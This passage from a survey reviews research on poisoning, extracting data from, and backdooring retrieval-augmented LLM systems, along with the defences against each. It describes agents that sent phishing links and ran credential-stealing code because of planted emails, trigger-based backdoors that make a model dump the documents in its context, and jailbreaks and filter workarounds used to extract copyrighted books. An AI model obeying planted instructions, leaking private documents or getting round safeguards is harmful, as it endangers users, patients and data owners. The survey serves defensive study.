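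Whether an attack succeeded depended on how well the fifth-ranked genuine passage matched the question. The size of the collection made no visible difference. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, that passage had an average similarity of about 0.64 to the question, and every attack succeeded. On MS-MARCO, the average was about 0.75 where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed.

All eight embedding models that Chang and colleagues tested were vulnerable, including the newest and largest, but the attacker has to know or guess which one the system uses. Triggers built with a small Qwen model reached the top five results of an OpenAI model only 10% of the time, while those built with the OpenAI model averaged 74% across the eight.

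Once the retriever returned the text, small open models nearly always gave the fixed answer. Agents were less predictable. Chang and colleagues gave agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a bankrupt energy company's email, and ten questions about subjects that came up often in it. They planted one email per question and ran each test five times. These are the results for emails that combined the trigger, a copy of the question and the instruction:

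| What the email told the agent to do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Include a phishing link in an email | 84% | 74% |
| Copy the hostile instructions into that email | 18% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Run a program that steals login keys (single agent) | 2% | 22% |
| The same, in a team of agents | 80% | 36% |

The retriever returned these emails in at least 98% of runs. In the self-copying test with GPT-4o, a copied question without the trigger reached the top five only 56% of the time, because the agents often rewrote the user's question before searching. An attacker who knows the user's question may therefore still not know the search query.

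GPT-4o almost never ran the hostile program when it worked alone, but it usually did in a team of agents. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the agent that runs code receives the program from a teammate and never sees the email it came from. The experiment used only ten questions about one mailbox, so its estimates are rough, and both models date from 2024. Still, it shows that one email can take an attack from retrieval to action even when many genuine emails cover the same subject.

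Three simple defences did little to stop the attack. Rewording the user's question lowered retrieval of the poisoned text by less than ten points on most collections, and optimising the trigger for several wordings at once reversed the drop. A filter for unnatural text worked only until the attacker repeated the poisoned text, which made it look more predictable. Randomly masking words left enough of the trigger intact for the attack to work. Chang and colleagues did not test the attack on systems that use keyword search or a second round of ranking.

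### Hybrid search and rerankers

That gap matters because hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, has become the mainstream design, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A second model, the reranker, often reorders the candidates before the answering model reads them.

Thornton tested hybrid search against an attack that needs two planted documents to appear together. On 67,941 security questions and answers, embedding search returned both documents in 19 of 50 attacks, and hybrid search in none. When the attacker also optimised for keywords, the attack succeeded 20% to 44% of the time, in 25 trials on a much smaller store. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, however, hybrid search returned both documents in all 25 attacks. Thornton counts these as failed attacks because the documents also turned up for harmless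 questions and so weren't stealthy, but the planted text still reached the model.

Hybrid search probably works best against strings tuned to an embedding model, because those strings may share few words with the question. It should help much less against an attacker who copies the question, since the copy matches every keyword.

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang et al., 2026) tested seven attacks on a complete product-search pipeline built on Amazon data. The retriever picked ten products, the reranker cut them to five, and the model recommended three. The attacker added text to the listing of the product that the reranker originally ranked tenth.

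A stock instruction to override the model's task got the product recommended 44% of the time when the researchers guaranteed its retrieval, but only 15% when the search had to find it, because the added instruction made the listing a poorer match for the query. Three gradient attacks succeeded about 2% of the time or less in both conditions. Persuasive text that a language model wrote and revised held up best when the search had to find it, and the three attacks of this kind succeeded 40%, 47% and 54% of the time. The most successful one did slightly better with the search than with guaranteed retrieval, because its text repeated the customer's query.

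The reranker helped some attackers because it is also a language model, and persuasive text can influence its rankings. Yin and colleagues used one small model, Qwen3-8B, for both reranking and answering, partly because it was known to be vulnerable, so a stronger model might be harder to attack. Still, a realistic pipeline seems to weaken the most technical attacks but not those that read like ordinary sales copy.

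### When other documents disagree

Competing evidence weakens an attack most when the attacker can plant only one text. In Munir and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, when fifty texts were retrieved per question, PoisonedRAG's success rate rose from 0% with one planted text to 66% with five. CorruptRAG holds up much better against competing evidence.

Some of the published success also comes from how researchers count it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one text per question and gave Llama-3-8B, a small open model, five retrieved passages. The false answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies on HotpotQA and 64 of 100 on Natural Questions. When another model judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer, the counts dropped to 35 and 42. On HotpotQA, 17 replies had contained it before any attack.

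Newer models vary widely in how well they resist poisoning. *DisarmRAG* (2025) reports that ordinary poisoning succeeded less than 31% of the time against two self-correcting reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ. The paper's own attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, but it tampers with the retriever, which takes far more access than adding a document. Thornton placed harmful documents directly in the context of five models and tested each in 15 scenarios. GPT-5.3 passed on the attacker's instructions in 7 of the 15 scenarios, and Llama 4 did so in 14.

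### Tests on public search products

In the best-known test of a live product, BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article that ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs (*I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, 2026). He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest he had invented. He posted the article on his personal website, which he says gets little traffic (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Scientific American). ChatGPT and Google's AI then repeated the claim to people who asked.

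Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone had ever searched for this subject, so a single page could easily dominate it. This is an extreme case of the effect Chang and colleagues measured. When no genuine page exists, the planted one has almost nothing to outrank, and the model reads nothing that contradicts it. The attacker doesn't need a trigger fragment or even the exact question.

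In May, Google tightened its policy on manipulating AI answers, according to ForkLog's *Google Intensifies Efforts Against AI Search Manipulation*. Offending sites can now lose their ranking or disappear from the results. 24 Канал's Russian-language report *AI-чатботы легко обмануть* says researchers still planted other invented facts after the change.

Germain's test is a single success with no count of failed attempts, and it doesn't show that one page could change an answer about a common medicine. But many ordinary questions have few sources. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes finding, while finishing a story, that Google's AI answers drew on a real company's fictional website. The phone numbers listed for this supposed oil storage multinational also belonged to a baklava caterer and a taxi service. Private individuals also tend to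 have few sources about them. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the FBI's allegation that a man got Google's AI Overviews to present him as an NFL player.

One published correction may not be enough to fix a chatbot's answer. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots about false claims that were circulating online. Several chatbots gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published an article on the claim.

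### Filtering suspicious texts

Filters inspect the retrieved texts and remove suspicious ones before the model answers. TrustRAG groups texts by similarity to find planted ones, then has the model weigh what remains against its own knowledge. TRIS, by Munir and colleagues, applies up to three checks:

1. It computes new embeddings with a different model, sorts the texts into clusters and keeps the largest cluster.
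2. It drops any text whose opening closely copies the question.
3. If needed, a language model compares each text with what it already believes and rejects clear contradictions.

Munir and colleagues tested both filters against PoisonedRAG, retrieving fifty texts. Each cell below gives the attack's success rate, followed by the share of correct answers.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
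|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – / 76% | – / 74% | – / 82% |
| Attack, no filter | 67% / 33% | 87% / 13% | 64% / 32% |
| TrustRAG, without its model check | 2% / 74% | 11% / 57% | 20% / 60% |
| TRIS, first two checks | 3% / 74% | 14% / 58% | 4% / 76% |

With only the first two checks, a question takes about a third of a second. But TRIS needs many texts to compare. When the system retrieved only five, attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time.

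An attacker who knows about TRIS can reword the copied question. This barely affects the planted text's rank but gets it past the second check, raising the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 3% to 32%. Turning on the third check lowers this to 15% but adds 16 to 19 seconds per question. TrustRAG with its own model check did about equally well against such attackers in a test with 30 questions. Munir and colleagues have not tested TRIS against an attacker who also knows which embedding model it uses.

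Dahal and Xiong found that TrustRAG also made answers harder to judge. It reduced endorsements of the false answer from 35 to 11 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 7 on Natural Questions. But on 200 HotpotQA questions with no attack, the judging model couldn't classify 147 of TrustRAG's answers as right or wrong, compared with 80 for the undefended system. Researchers who count only the attacks a filter prevents won't notice if it also makes answers vague.

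Filters that need less computation can fail abruptly. Dahal and Xiong tried detectors that look for unusual gaps or spread in the retrieval scores, set to flag about 1% of clean questions. On HotpotQA, the detectors caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks that used one planted text but none of the 96 that used five, presumably because five planted texts score alike. Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence backfired, raising endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA.

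Yin and colleagues trained a small classifier on examples of the seven attacks in their study, and it caught nearly all of them. But when one document in ten was hostile, about 29% of its alarms were false. The ready-made detectors they tried missed the two most effective attacks almost entirely. An attacker who writes in a new style might also get past the trained classifier.

### Isolating documents and voting

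Another approach stops one document from influencing how the model reads the others. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, then builds the final answer from keywords that appear in enough of those answers. The answer from a planted text still counts, but an instruction in that text to disregard the travel policy can't affect how the model reads the policy, because the model never reads the two together.

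With this design, researchers can prove for some questions that no planted text will spoil the answer, as long as the number of planted passages stays within a set limit. Xu and colleagues report that accuracy certified in this way was 69% to 71% on a set of multiple-choice questions and 31% to 38% on open-ended ones. Because the proof covers every possible text, it holds even if an attacker within the limit knows about the defence.

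Voting among retrieved passages can fail when planted texts outnumber accurate ones. If only two passages in the company's store state the true hotel limit for Lisbon, three planted texts can outvote them. Zhang and colleagues found that relevant passages were often that scarce. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of RobustRAG on Natural Questions. With one planted text, it cut endorsements of the false answer from 42 to 20. With five planted texts, which could fill all of the top five results, it endorsed the false answer in 57% of the cases with a clear verdict.

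Voting also requires many model calls. Munir and colleagues counted 31 to 36 per question when the system retrieved fifty texts. At the best setting they found, attacks succeeded 7% of the time on Natural Questions, but only 37% of answers were correct. On HotpotQA the figures were 3% and 67%. Both tests used just 30 questions.

### Checking where a document came from

Filtering and voting both assess a text by its content, whereas provenance checks verify who supplied the document and whether anyone has changed it since. For example, a company could restrict its system to the travel department's signed documents for questions about hotel limits. The system would then exclude the brochure from Lisbon, however well it matched the question.

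Researchers have largely neglected defences based on provenance. Xu and colleagues surveyed 42 studies of planting attacks but found only two defences built mainly around it. One divides control of sources among several parties, and the other attaches cryptographic proof to the path from evidence to answer. The main drawback is reduced coverage, since a strict list of sources excludes much of what makes search useful. Somebody also has to maintain the list. An informed attacker would try to take over an approved account or persuade an approved author to copy the false claim. A signature only identifies who submitted a document, so it doesn't help if that person was wrong.

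Shops and search engines can use weaker signals of origin. Yin and colleagues mention ratings, reviews and sales history, which are harder for a seller to forge than a product description.

### Tracing a wrong answer

The remaining family traces an answer back to the text that caused it. RAGForensics starts from an answer that somebody suspects and uses a language model to search the store for the passages responsible. Its drawback is that a user has to notice the error first.

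*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which checks retrieved texts for poisoning before the system answers. It uses the model's gradients to find the words in each text that most influence the output. If the same influential words appear in several texts, TRACE flags an attack, and those words often reveal the answer the attacker wanted. With five planted texts per question, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks on three small models, compared with 85% to 99% for RAGForensics. It took about one second per question on two of the models and nine seconds on the third, while RAGForensics took between five and 17 seconds.

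Those detection rates were measured at a sensitive setting. At a more balanced one, TRACE caught 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. Genuine documents also repeat one another, and the false alarm rate was 39% in 17 cases chosen because several genuine passages supported the right answer. TRACE also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial services.

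TRACE's alarm depends on repetition across at least three texts, so an attacker who knows about it can evade it by planting one text instead of five. But the attack is then less likely to succeed, and score detectors and voting both work best against a single planted text.

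## How can documents be extracted from a retrieval system?

An attacker may be able to extract documents from a store just by asking the chatbot questions, and doesn't have to put anything into the store. Suppose a clinic builds a public chatbot that retrieves from its past conversations with patients. The clinic never meant to show anyone those conversations, but the model can repeat whatever the retriever puts into its context.

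*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) divides the attacker's work into a retrieval challenge and a generation challenge. The query has to make the retriever return documents the attacker doesn't have yet and make the model reproduce them closely. Most attackers therefore write each query in two parts, much as PoisonedRAG does with planted text. One part brings in documents and changes with every query, while the other tells the model to repeat its context and usually stays the same.

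### Covering the store

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data*, a paper that also describes a self-copying prompt, built a medical chatbot on 1,000 real conversations between patients and doctors. They sent it 800 queries, each containing the same jailbreak, and the system retrieved 20 documents per query. They chose the changing part of the query in three ways:

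- *Random words.* They drew 20 tokens at random.
- *English-like points.* They picked random points in the region of the embedding space where English text tends to lie, and searched for a string whose embedding was close to each point.
- *Adaptive steering.* After each reply, they averaged the embeddings of the documents extracted so far, picked a point far from that average and searched for a string close to it.

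Adaptive steering recovered 80.6% of the documents. The other two methods recovered less than 20%.

The poor result for random words is surprising at first. If each query had returned 20 documents drawn at random from the 1,000, the expected share recovered after *T* queries would have been

1 − (1 − 20/1000)^*T*,

which is already 87% after 100 queries. Random words must therefore keep returning the same documents. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, explain that strings of random tokens have embeddings unlike those of natural language, so the same few documents tend to be the nearest ones each time.

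Steering reduces this repetition. In the embedding space, the clinic's conversations about back pain lie close together, some way from those about skin rashes. Two queries that land among the back-pain conversations will return mostly the same ones. An attacker who knows where the extracted documents lie can aim the next query elsewhere. Steering was far from perfect, since 800 steered queries still recovered fewer documents than 100 truly random draws would have.

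The share of stored documents recovered also depended on the system. Across five embedding algorithms, Cohen and colleagues recovered between 80.4% and 98.8%, although the paper's abstract gives the top figure as 99.8%. Retrieving five documents per query instead of 20 cut the share from 80.6% to 43.4%. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, repeated only about four of the 20 documents it received, and the attack recovered 42.9% of the store.

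These experiments assume the attacker knows which embedding algorithm the chatbot uses and can run it. Otherwise, the attacker can't tell where a query will be in the embedding space.

The obvious defense is to limit the number of queries each user can make. If the clinic allowed 50 a day, 800 queries would take one user 16 days. But Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, so a rate limit mostly increases the effort an attack takes.

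### When the attacker doesn't know the embedding model

Qi, Sahu and colleagues found that adaptive steering worked well when the attacker and the retriever used the same embedding model, but much worse when they used different ones. Attacks in which a language model writes the queries worked about equally well either way, probably because different embedding models tend to rate the same ordinary sentences as similar.

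*Pirates of the RAG* (2024) showed that an attacker could automate such an attack with a freely available language model and embedding model. RAG-Thief, as *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes it, uses a small language model to guess the text before and after each newly extracted passage, then sends the guesses as queries. Because the guesses resemble the neighbouring passages, the retriever is likely to return those passages, and the attacker works outward from the first one found. CopyBreak works similarly but also occasionally sends queries on distant subjects.

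Qi, Sahu and colleagues compared six ways of choosing queries by the share of retrieved documents that were new. They also tested a similarity threshold, a defence in which the system returns a document only if it is similar enough to the question. These are averages over four collections:

| How the attacker chooses queries | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
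| Random sentences from a language model | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Strings aimed at the embeddings of real English sentences | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| Adaptive steering | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| Ordinary questions on chosen topics | 24.5% | 31.3% |

Targeting real English sentences worked nearly as well as adaptive steering. Much of the benefit may therefore come from searching where documents are likely to be, and less from tracking what the attacker has already extracted.

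The threshold weakened the steered attacks most, because their strings aren't very similar to any document. It raised the figure for ordinary questions. The figure is the share of retrieved documents that are new, so it can rise when the threshold reduces the number retrieved. A cosine threshold of 0.5 or more stopped nearly all extraction, but it also made the system miss many documents that honest users needed.

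*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack that seems to work even when the attacker doesn't know the target's embedding model. The attacker takes a passage that has already been extracted and swaps some of its tokens until its embedding has moved a chosen distance, as measured by a different embedding model from the target's. The altered passage is then used as a query. Because it differs only a little from a real passage, it stays close to the subjects in the store, which may be why the attack works.

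The SNAPRAG attack recovered up to 96.9% of a document store within a fixed number of queries. In the best case, it recovered half of a store with about a seventh of the queries that earlier attacks needed. Coşğun and colleagues also tested attacks on five systems that screened both questions and replies. SNAPRAG was the most effective attack on four of them, where it recovered 50.7% to 96.3% of the documents.

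### Getting the model to repeat what it reads

Getting a model to repeat retrieved text can be surprisingly easy. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a store from 1,165 Wikipedia articles that were too new to be in the models' training data. They sent 230 old trivia questions, each with a plain request to copy out the preceding text, and scored the overlap between the reply and the retrieved text from 0 to 100.

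Larger models generally copied more. Llama 2 scored 80 with 7 billion parameters, 84 with 13 billion and 90 with 70 billion, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 99. But size doesn't fully explain the scores, because SOLAR, with 10.7 billion parameters, scored only 46. Training to follow instructions had a much larger effect. In four pairs of models, the version with this training scored about 66 points higher on average. The attacker makes the request as a user, so a model trained to do what users ask is more likely to comply.

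The same researchers tested 25 GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that people build by adding their own files. In March 2024, all 25 leaked text from those files within two queries. With 100 queries, the researchers copied 41% of a 77,000-word book, or about 32,000 words. The same number of queries copied only 3% of a 1,569,000-word collection, but that was more text, about 47,000 words. A large store loses a smaller share to the same number of queries, but that share can still include private information such as a patient's records.

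A developer can tell the model never to repeat its context. This works against some handwritten requests, and Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MARAGE*, tried to defeat it by searching for a string of tokens instead of writing a request. Call the retrieved text *d*, with tokens *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, and the whole prompt *p*, which ends with the string *s*. The search looks for the *s* that minimises

−Σᵢ αⁱ log P(*d*ᵢ | *p*, *d*₁, …, *d*ᵢ₋₁),

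summed over 50 sample texts. The sum is small when the model is likely to reproduce the text token by token. Because α is less than 1, the first tokens count most. A model that has copied the beginning of a passage tends to continue, so getting it started matters more than the rest. With α at 0.9, one model reproduced the entire text in 80% of tests, compared with 29% when all tokens counted equally.

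This is a white-box method, but the strings also work on other models. Hu and colleagues optimised strings against five models, which then reproduced the whole text 47% to 89% of the time on a difficult collection of web pages, compared with 8% to 60% for a handwritten request. They then optimised strings on three models together and tried them on six others. Success rates ranged from 63% to 100% on a collection of shorter biology texts, though these rates apparently count an attempt as successful if any of the three resulting strings worked.

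Telling the model not to repeat its context lowered MARAGE's success rate only from 79.6% to 78.8%. But Hu and colleagues supplied the retrieved text directly, so they didn't test whether the string MARAGE adds to the query would interfere with retrieval. Nearly all the models they tested were small and open.

Checking the output is a better defence than giving the model another instruction. Ordinary software can compare the answer with the retrieved passages and block it if long stretches match. The check doesn't have to recognise the attack, so it works the same way whether the attacker used a strange string or a polite request. The model can also be told to summarise the retrieved text and include only what the question requires. In tests by Qi, Sahu and colleagues on a Vietnamese medical collection, this cut the copying score of an attack with random queries from 100% to 4%.

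### Extraction through ordinary questions

Detectors can easily recognise many extraction prompts. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on two detectors, the commercial product Lakera Guard and GPT-4o given a few examples of what to look for. Both flagged nearly every prompt of the kind Cohen and colleagues had used. GPT-4o flagged 93% of the prompts that only asked the model to repeat its context, but Lakera Guard flagged only 13%.

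IKEA, the attack in *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), therefore asks natural-sounding questions about topics the document store probably covers, instead of asking the system to copy its documents. When a topic produces useful answers, the attacker asks about related topics, and otherwise moves on. In Qi, Sahu and colleagues' comparison, a filter that rejected suspicious questions blocked most queries from the other five attacks but was ineffective against IKEA.

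With this disguise, the attacker gets less exact text. On Chinese and Vietnamese medical collections, IKEA's score for word-for-word copying was 2% or lower, because the model answered in its own words. How much that matters depends on the attacker's goal. A rival who wants to copy a paid chatbot's medical knowledge can still use a paraphrased diagnosis.

The attacker must also work out which parts of an answer came from the private store rather than from the model's training. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* does this by comparing the system's answers with those of a model that has no access to the documents. A classifier trained on the differences picked out the private passages with over 90% accuracy when the store covered a single field.

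If both the question and the answer look normal, filters have little to catch. Per-user permissions don't rely on catching anything. The retriever searches only the documents that the person asking is allowed to open, so even a perfect extraction attack yields nothing that this person couldn't already read. This fails if the assistant searches with its own broader permissions. (Cohen and colleagues rate "access control" as useless against extraction, but they mean control over who can add documents.)

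Permissions suit a company whose employees have different access rights, but they don't help the clinic, because its chatbot answers strangers from one shared store. The clinic would have to remove names and other identifying details from the conversations before indexing them, or leave out the most sensitive ones.

### Is this document in the store?

In membership inference, an attacker already has a document and wants to know only whether the store contains it. A publisher might use this to check whether a company has indexed its books without permission. It can also violate people's privacy, since confirming that a patient's file is in an addiction clinic's store reveals that the person was probably treated there.

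Earlier methods often asked the system directly whether a text was in its context, which is easy to detect. Naseh and colleagues ask about the content instead:

1. A language model reads the document and writes a one-sentence description, followed by 30 yes-or-no questions that the document answers.
2. A second model answers the questions with the document in front of it. These answers serve as the key.
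3. The attacker sends each question to the chatbot together with the description, which helps the retriever find the document if it is there.
4. The attacker compares the chatbot's answers with the key.

If *r*ᵢ is the chatbot's answer to question *i* and *g*ᵢ is the answer in the key, the score is

*S* = (1/30) Σᵢ (𝟙[*r*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ] − λ 𝟙[*r*ᵢ = "I don't know"]).

Each correct answer raises the score, and each "I don't know" lowers it by an amount that depends on λ, because a system that has the document should rarely give that answer. A high score suggests that the document is in the store.

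Naseh and colleagues tried this on three collections of scientific and medical documents, with four small models and a system that reworded every question before searching. For each collection, they tested 1,000 documents from the store and 1,000 from outside it. In random pairs of one stored and one outside document, the stored document scored higher 93% to 99.5% of the time. Preparing the questions and the key cost less than two cents per document. Lakera flagged 5% of the questions, and GPT-4o flagged about 1%.

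The attack is less reliable when the attacker must keep false alarms low. With the cut-off set so that 1% of outside documents were wrongly identified as members, the attack found between 26% and 91% of the real members. If an attacker at that cut-off checks 1,000 patient files, ten of which are in the store, and the attack finds half of those ten, it would correctly identify five files and wrongly flag about ten others. Short or generic documents are poor targets because the model may be able to answer questions about them from its training or from a similar document.

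Rate limits do little to stop an attack that uses only 30 questions, and an output check has nothing to block when each answer is just "yes" or "no". Retrieving more documents per question generally made the attack less accurate. Naseh and colleagues see no simple fix, because a system could hide which documents it holds only if it answered some questions wrongly or could answer equally well without them. Permissions still help where they are possible, since a document can't improve the answers given to a user who isn't allowed to search it.

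### Models with a hidden trigger

The chatbot's owner may also have installed a model that somebody else tampered with. Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples from their own field, or download one that others have fine-tuned. In *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) added false examples to the fine-tuning data. Each contained some documents, a question and a trigger word, and gave the documents as the correct answer. The model learned to copy out the documents in its context whenever the trigger appeared, and otherwise answered normally.

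False examples made up only 5% of the data. On Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, the trigger produced word-for-word copies in 94.1% of attempts, averaged over four sets of medical questions. Three ordinary extraction prompts succeeded 1% of the time or less on the same model, apparently because it was bad at following such instructions. A hidden trigger can therefore extract documents from models on which ordinary prompts fail. It doesn't always work, though, as a Llama model copied its documents about 98% of the time or more on three sets of questions but only 31% of the time on the fourth.

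An output check would catch word-for-word copies, so Peng and colleagues also trained models to paraphrase the documents. This succeeded 63.6% of the time on Gemma. *RAGLeak* (2026) points out that paraphrases can lose or change important details, and has the model output the documents in an encoded form instead. The attacker can decode the reply, but a program that looks for words shared with the documents finds few.

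The main defense is to control where models and training data come from, which is hard for a company that downloads both. Access permissions also limit the damage, because a tampered model can copy only what the retriever gives it.

### Rebuilding text from leaked embeddings

An attacker who has stolen the vector database, where a RAG system stores its embeddings, can extract documents without querying the chatbot by using embedding inversion, which reconstructs a text from its embedding. Inversion resembles adaptive steering, which also searches for text to match a given list of numbers, but inversion has to find the original words, while steering can use gibberish as long as it matches.

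Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to reconstruct text from its embedding. The model generates a candidate text, compares the candidate's embedding with the stolen one, and repeatedly revises the text to bring the two closer. It exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 tokens long, or about a sentence or two. Longer passages are harder to recover because an embedding has the same number of entries however much text it represents.

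That method requires access to the embedding model that produced the stolen embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) loosened this requirement by translating embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, without any examples of the same text embedded by both. The translated embeddings revealed what many documents were about and some of their details, but not their exact wording.

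Rate limits and output checks don't stop an attacker who inverts stolen embeddings, because the attacker never sends a query. The company has to protect the embeddings as strictly as the documents, with the same access rules and encryption. Many vector databases also store each passage in plain text beside its embedding, so a thief who copies one of these databases can read the passages without inverting anything.

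## What can be extracted from the model and the servers that run it?

If the clinic had fine-tuned its chatbot on patients' conversations, the chatbot could leak their words even if the document store were secure. Training can leave whole passages in a model's parameters, and per-user permissions don't protect those passages because all users share the same parameters. The servers that run the model can also leak data, sometimes to people who never query it.

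### Why a model can repeat its training text

During training, the model predicts each next token in a passage, and software adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual token more probable. One adjustment usually has little effect. If the same passage turns up hundreds of times, the adjustments add up, and the model may come to predict every token of it with near certainty, which is called memorisation. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier research found that extractable memorisation rises consistently with both repetition and model size. Larger models presumably have more capacity to store details that help predict only one text.

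A small gain in certainty makes a passage much easier to recover. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measure this with the probability that a model continues a passage exactly. If *z* is the passage and its first *a* tokens serve as the prompt, the probability of getting the next *j* tokens right is

*p* = p(*z*ₐ₊₁ | *z*₁, …, *z*ₐ) × … × p(*z*ₐ₊ⱼ | *z*₁, …, *z*ₐ₊ⱼ₋₁).

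If a model assigns an average probability of 50% to each correct token in a 50-token text, its chance of reproducing the whole text is about one in a quadrillion. At 90% per token, the chance is about one in 200, and at 99% it is more than half.

### From scattered passages to whole books

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and others recovered hundreds of passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, without access to its internals. The passages matched the training data verbatim, and some were rare or sensitive.

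Training text is harder to extract from chatbots, because their developers train them to reply to a text instead of continuing it. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found a simple, repetitive request that made ChatGPT stop conversing and output training text. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. Each had at least 50 tokens, or roughly 38 words, that exactly matched text in a large collection that OpenAI had probably used for training. The longest passage was just over 4,000 characters, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Extracting books from production language models*.

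The book studies start from a known work and measure how much of it a model has memorized, whereas neither of the attacks above let the attacker choose what came out. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens from each position and computed the probability that it would produce the book's next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires the model to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

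Cooper and colleagues found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The sliding test supplies half of every passage, so it shows what a model has memorised, not what someone without the book could extract. But the researchers also extracted a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel from a prompt of only its first few words.

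They could do that partly because they controlled how the open model chose each token. Ahmed and colleagues had only ordinary customer access when they tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used an automated jailbreak that varied the request until one version worked. For the Harry Potter novel, this took 258 attempts on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1.

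Their measure is the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in order, in nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for the same Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
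| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but this may be because its safeguards worked better rather than because it had memorised less. Google's system also had a filter against reciting copyrighted text, which the researchers got around by changing their settings and wording.

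Ahmed and colleagues tried thirteen books, and most runs recovered 10% or less. Claude reproduced more than 94% of each of four books, two of which are still in copyright. As expected, the researchers recovered nothing from a novel published after the models' training ended. They told the companies about the method in September 2025, and 90 days later it still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested.

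Famous books are the easiest to extract because copies and quotations of them are all over the internet. A letter that appears once in the training data is probably much safer, though the rare passages in the 2021 study suggest that the risk isn't zero. The clinic's fine-tuning data would be more exposed if the clinic trained on the same conversations many times.

### Recovering part of the model

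An attacker may want the model itself instead of its training text. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of several OpenAI models by sending ordinary queries (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

The last layer turns the model's internal summary of a prompt into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

**z** = **W** *g*(*p*)

Here *g*(*p*) is the summary of prompt *p*, a list of *h* numbers, **W** is the layer, and **z** holds the *l* scores. A score list may have 100,000 entries, one per token in the vocabulary, but it is determined by only *h* numbers, and *h* is usually a few thousand. Once an attacker has collected *h* independent score lists, every further list is a combination of those. Counting the independent lists therefore reveals *h*, the model's width. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count stopped rising at about 2,048, which is its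 true width. Further algebra on the same lists gives **W** multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix, so the attacker learns the layer except for how its columns are mixed.

Companies didn't show customers the full lists of token scores. But OpenAI's interface gave log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could work out the hidden scores by combining these two features over many queries.

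Finding the width of OpenAI's small ada model cost $1, and extracting the whole layer cost $4. For babbage, a somewhat larger model, the costs were $2 and $12. Finding the widths of two GPT-3.5 models cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that extracting the full layers would have cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but they did not extract them, to protect the weights. OpenAI had approved the tests in advance and confirmed that the widths were right.

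OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues proposed, among other defences, stopping customers from using both features in the same query, because the attack costs about ten times as much with only one. They saw no obvious way to extend the method past one layer, and no immediate practical use for the layer they extracted. They left open whether such theft is a greater threat than distillation, which means training a competing model to imitate the target's replies.

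### What a shared cache reveals

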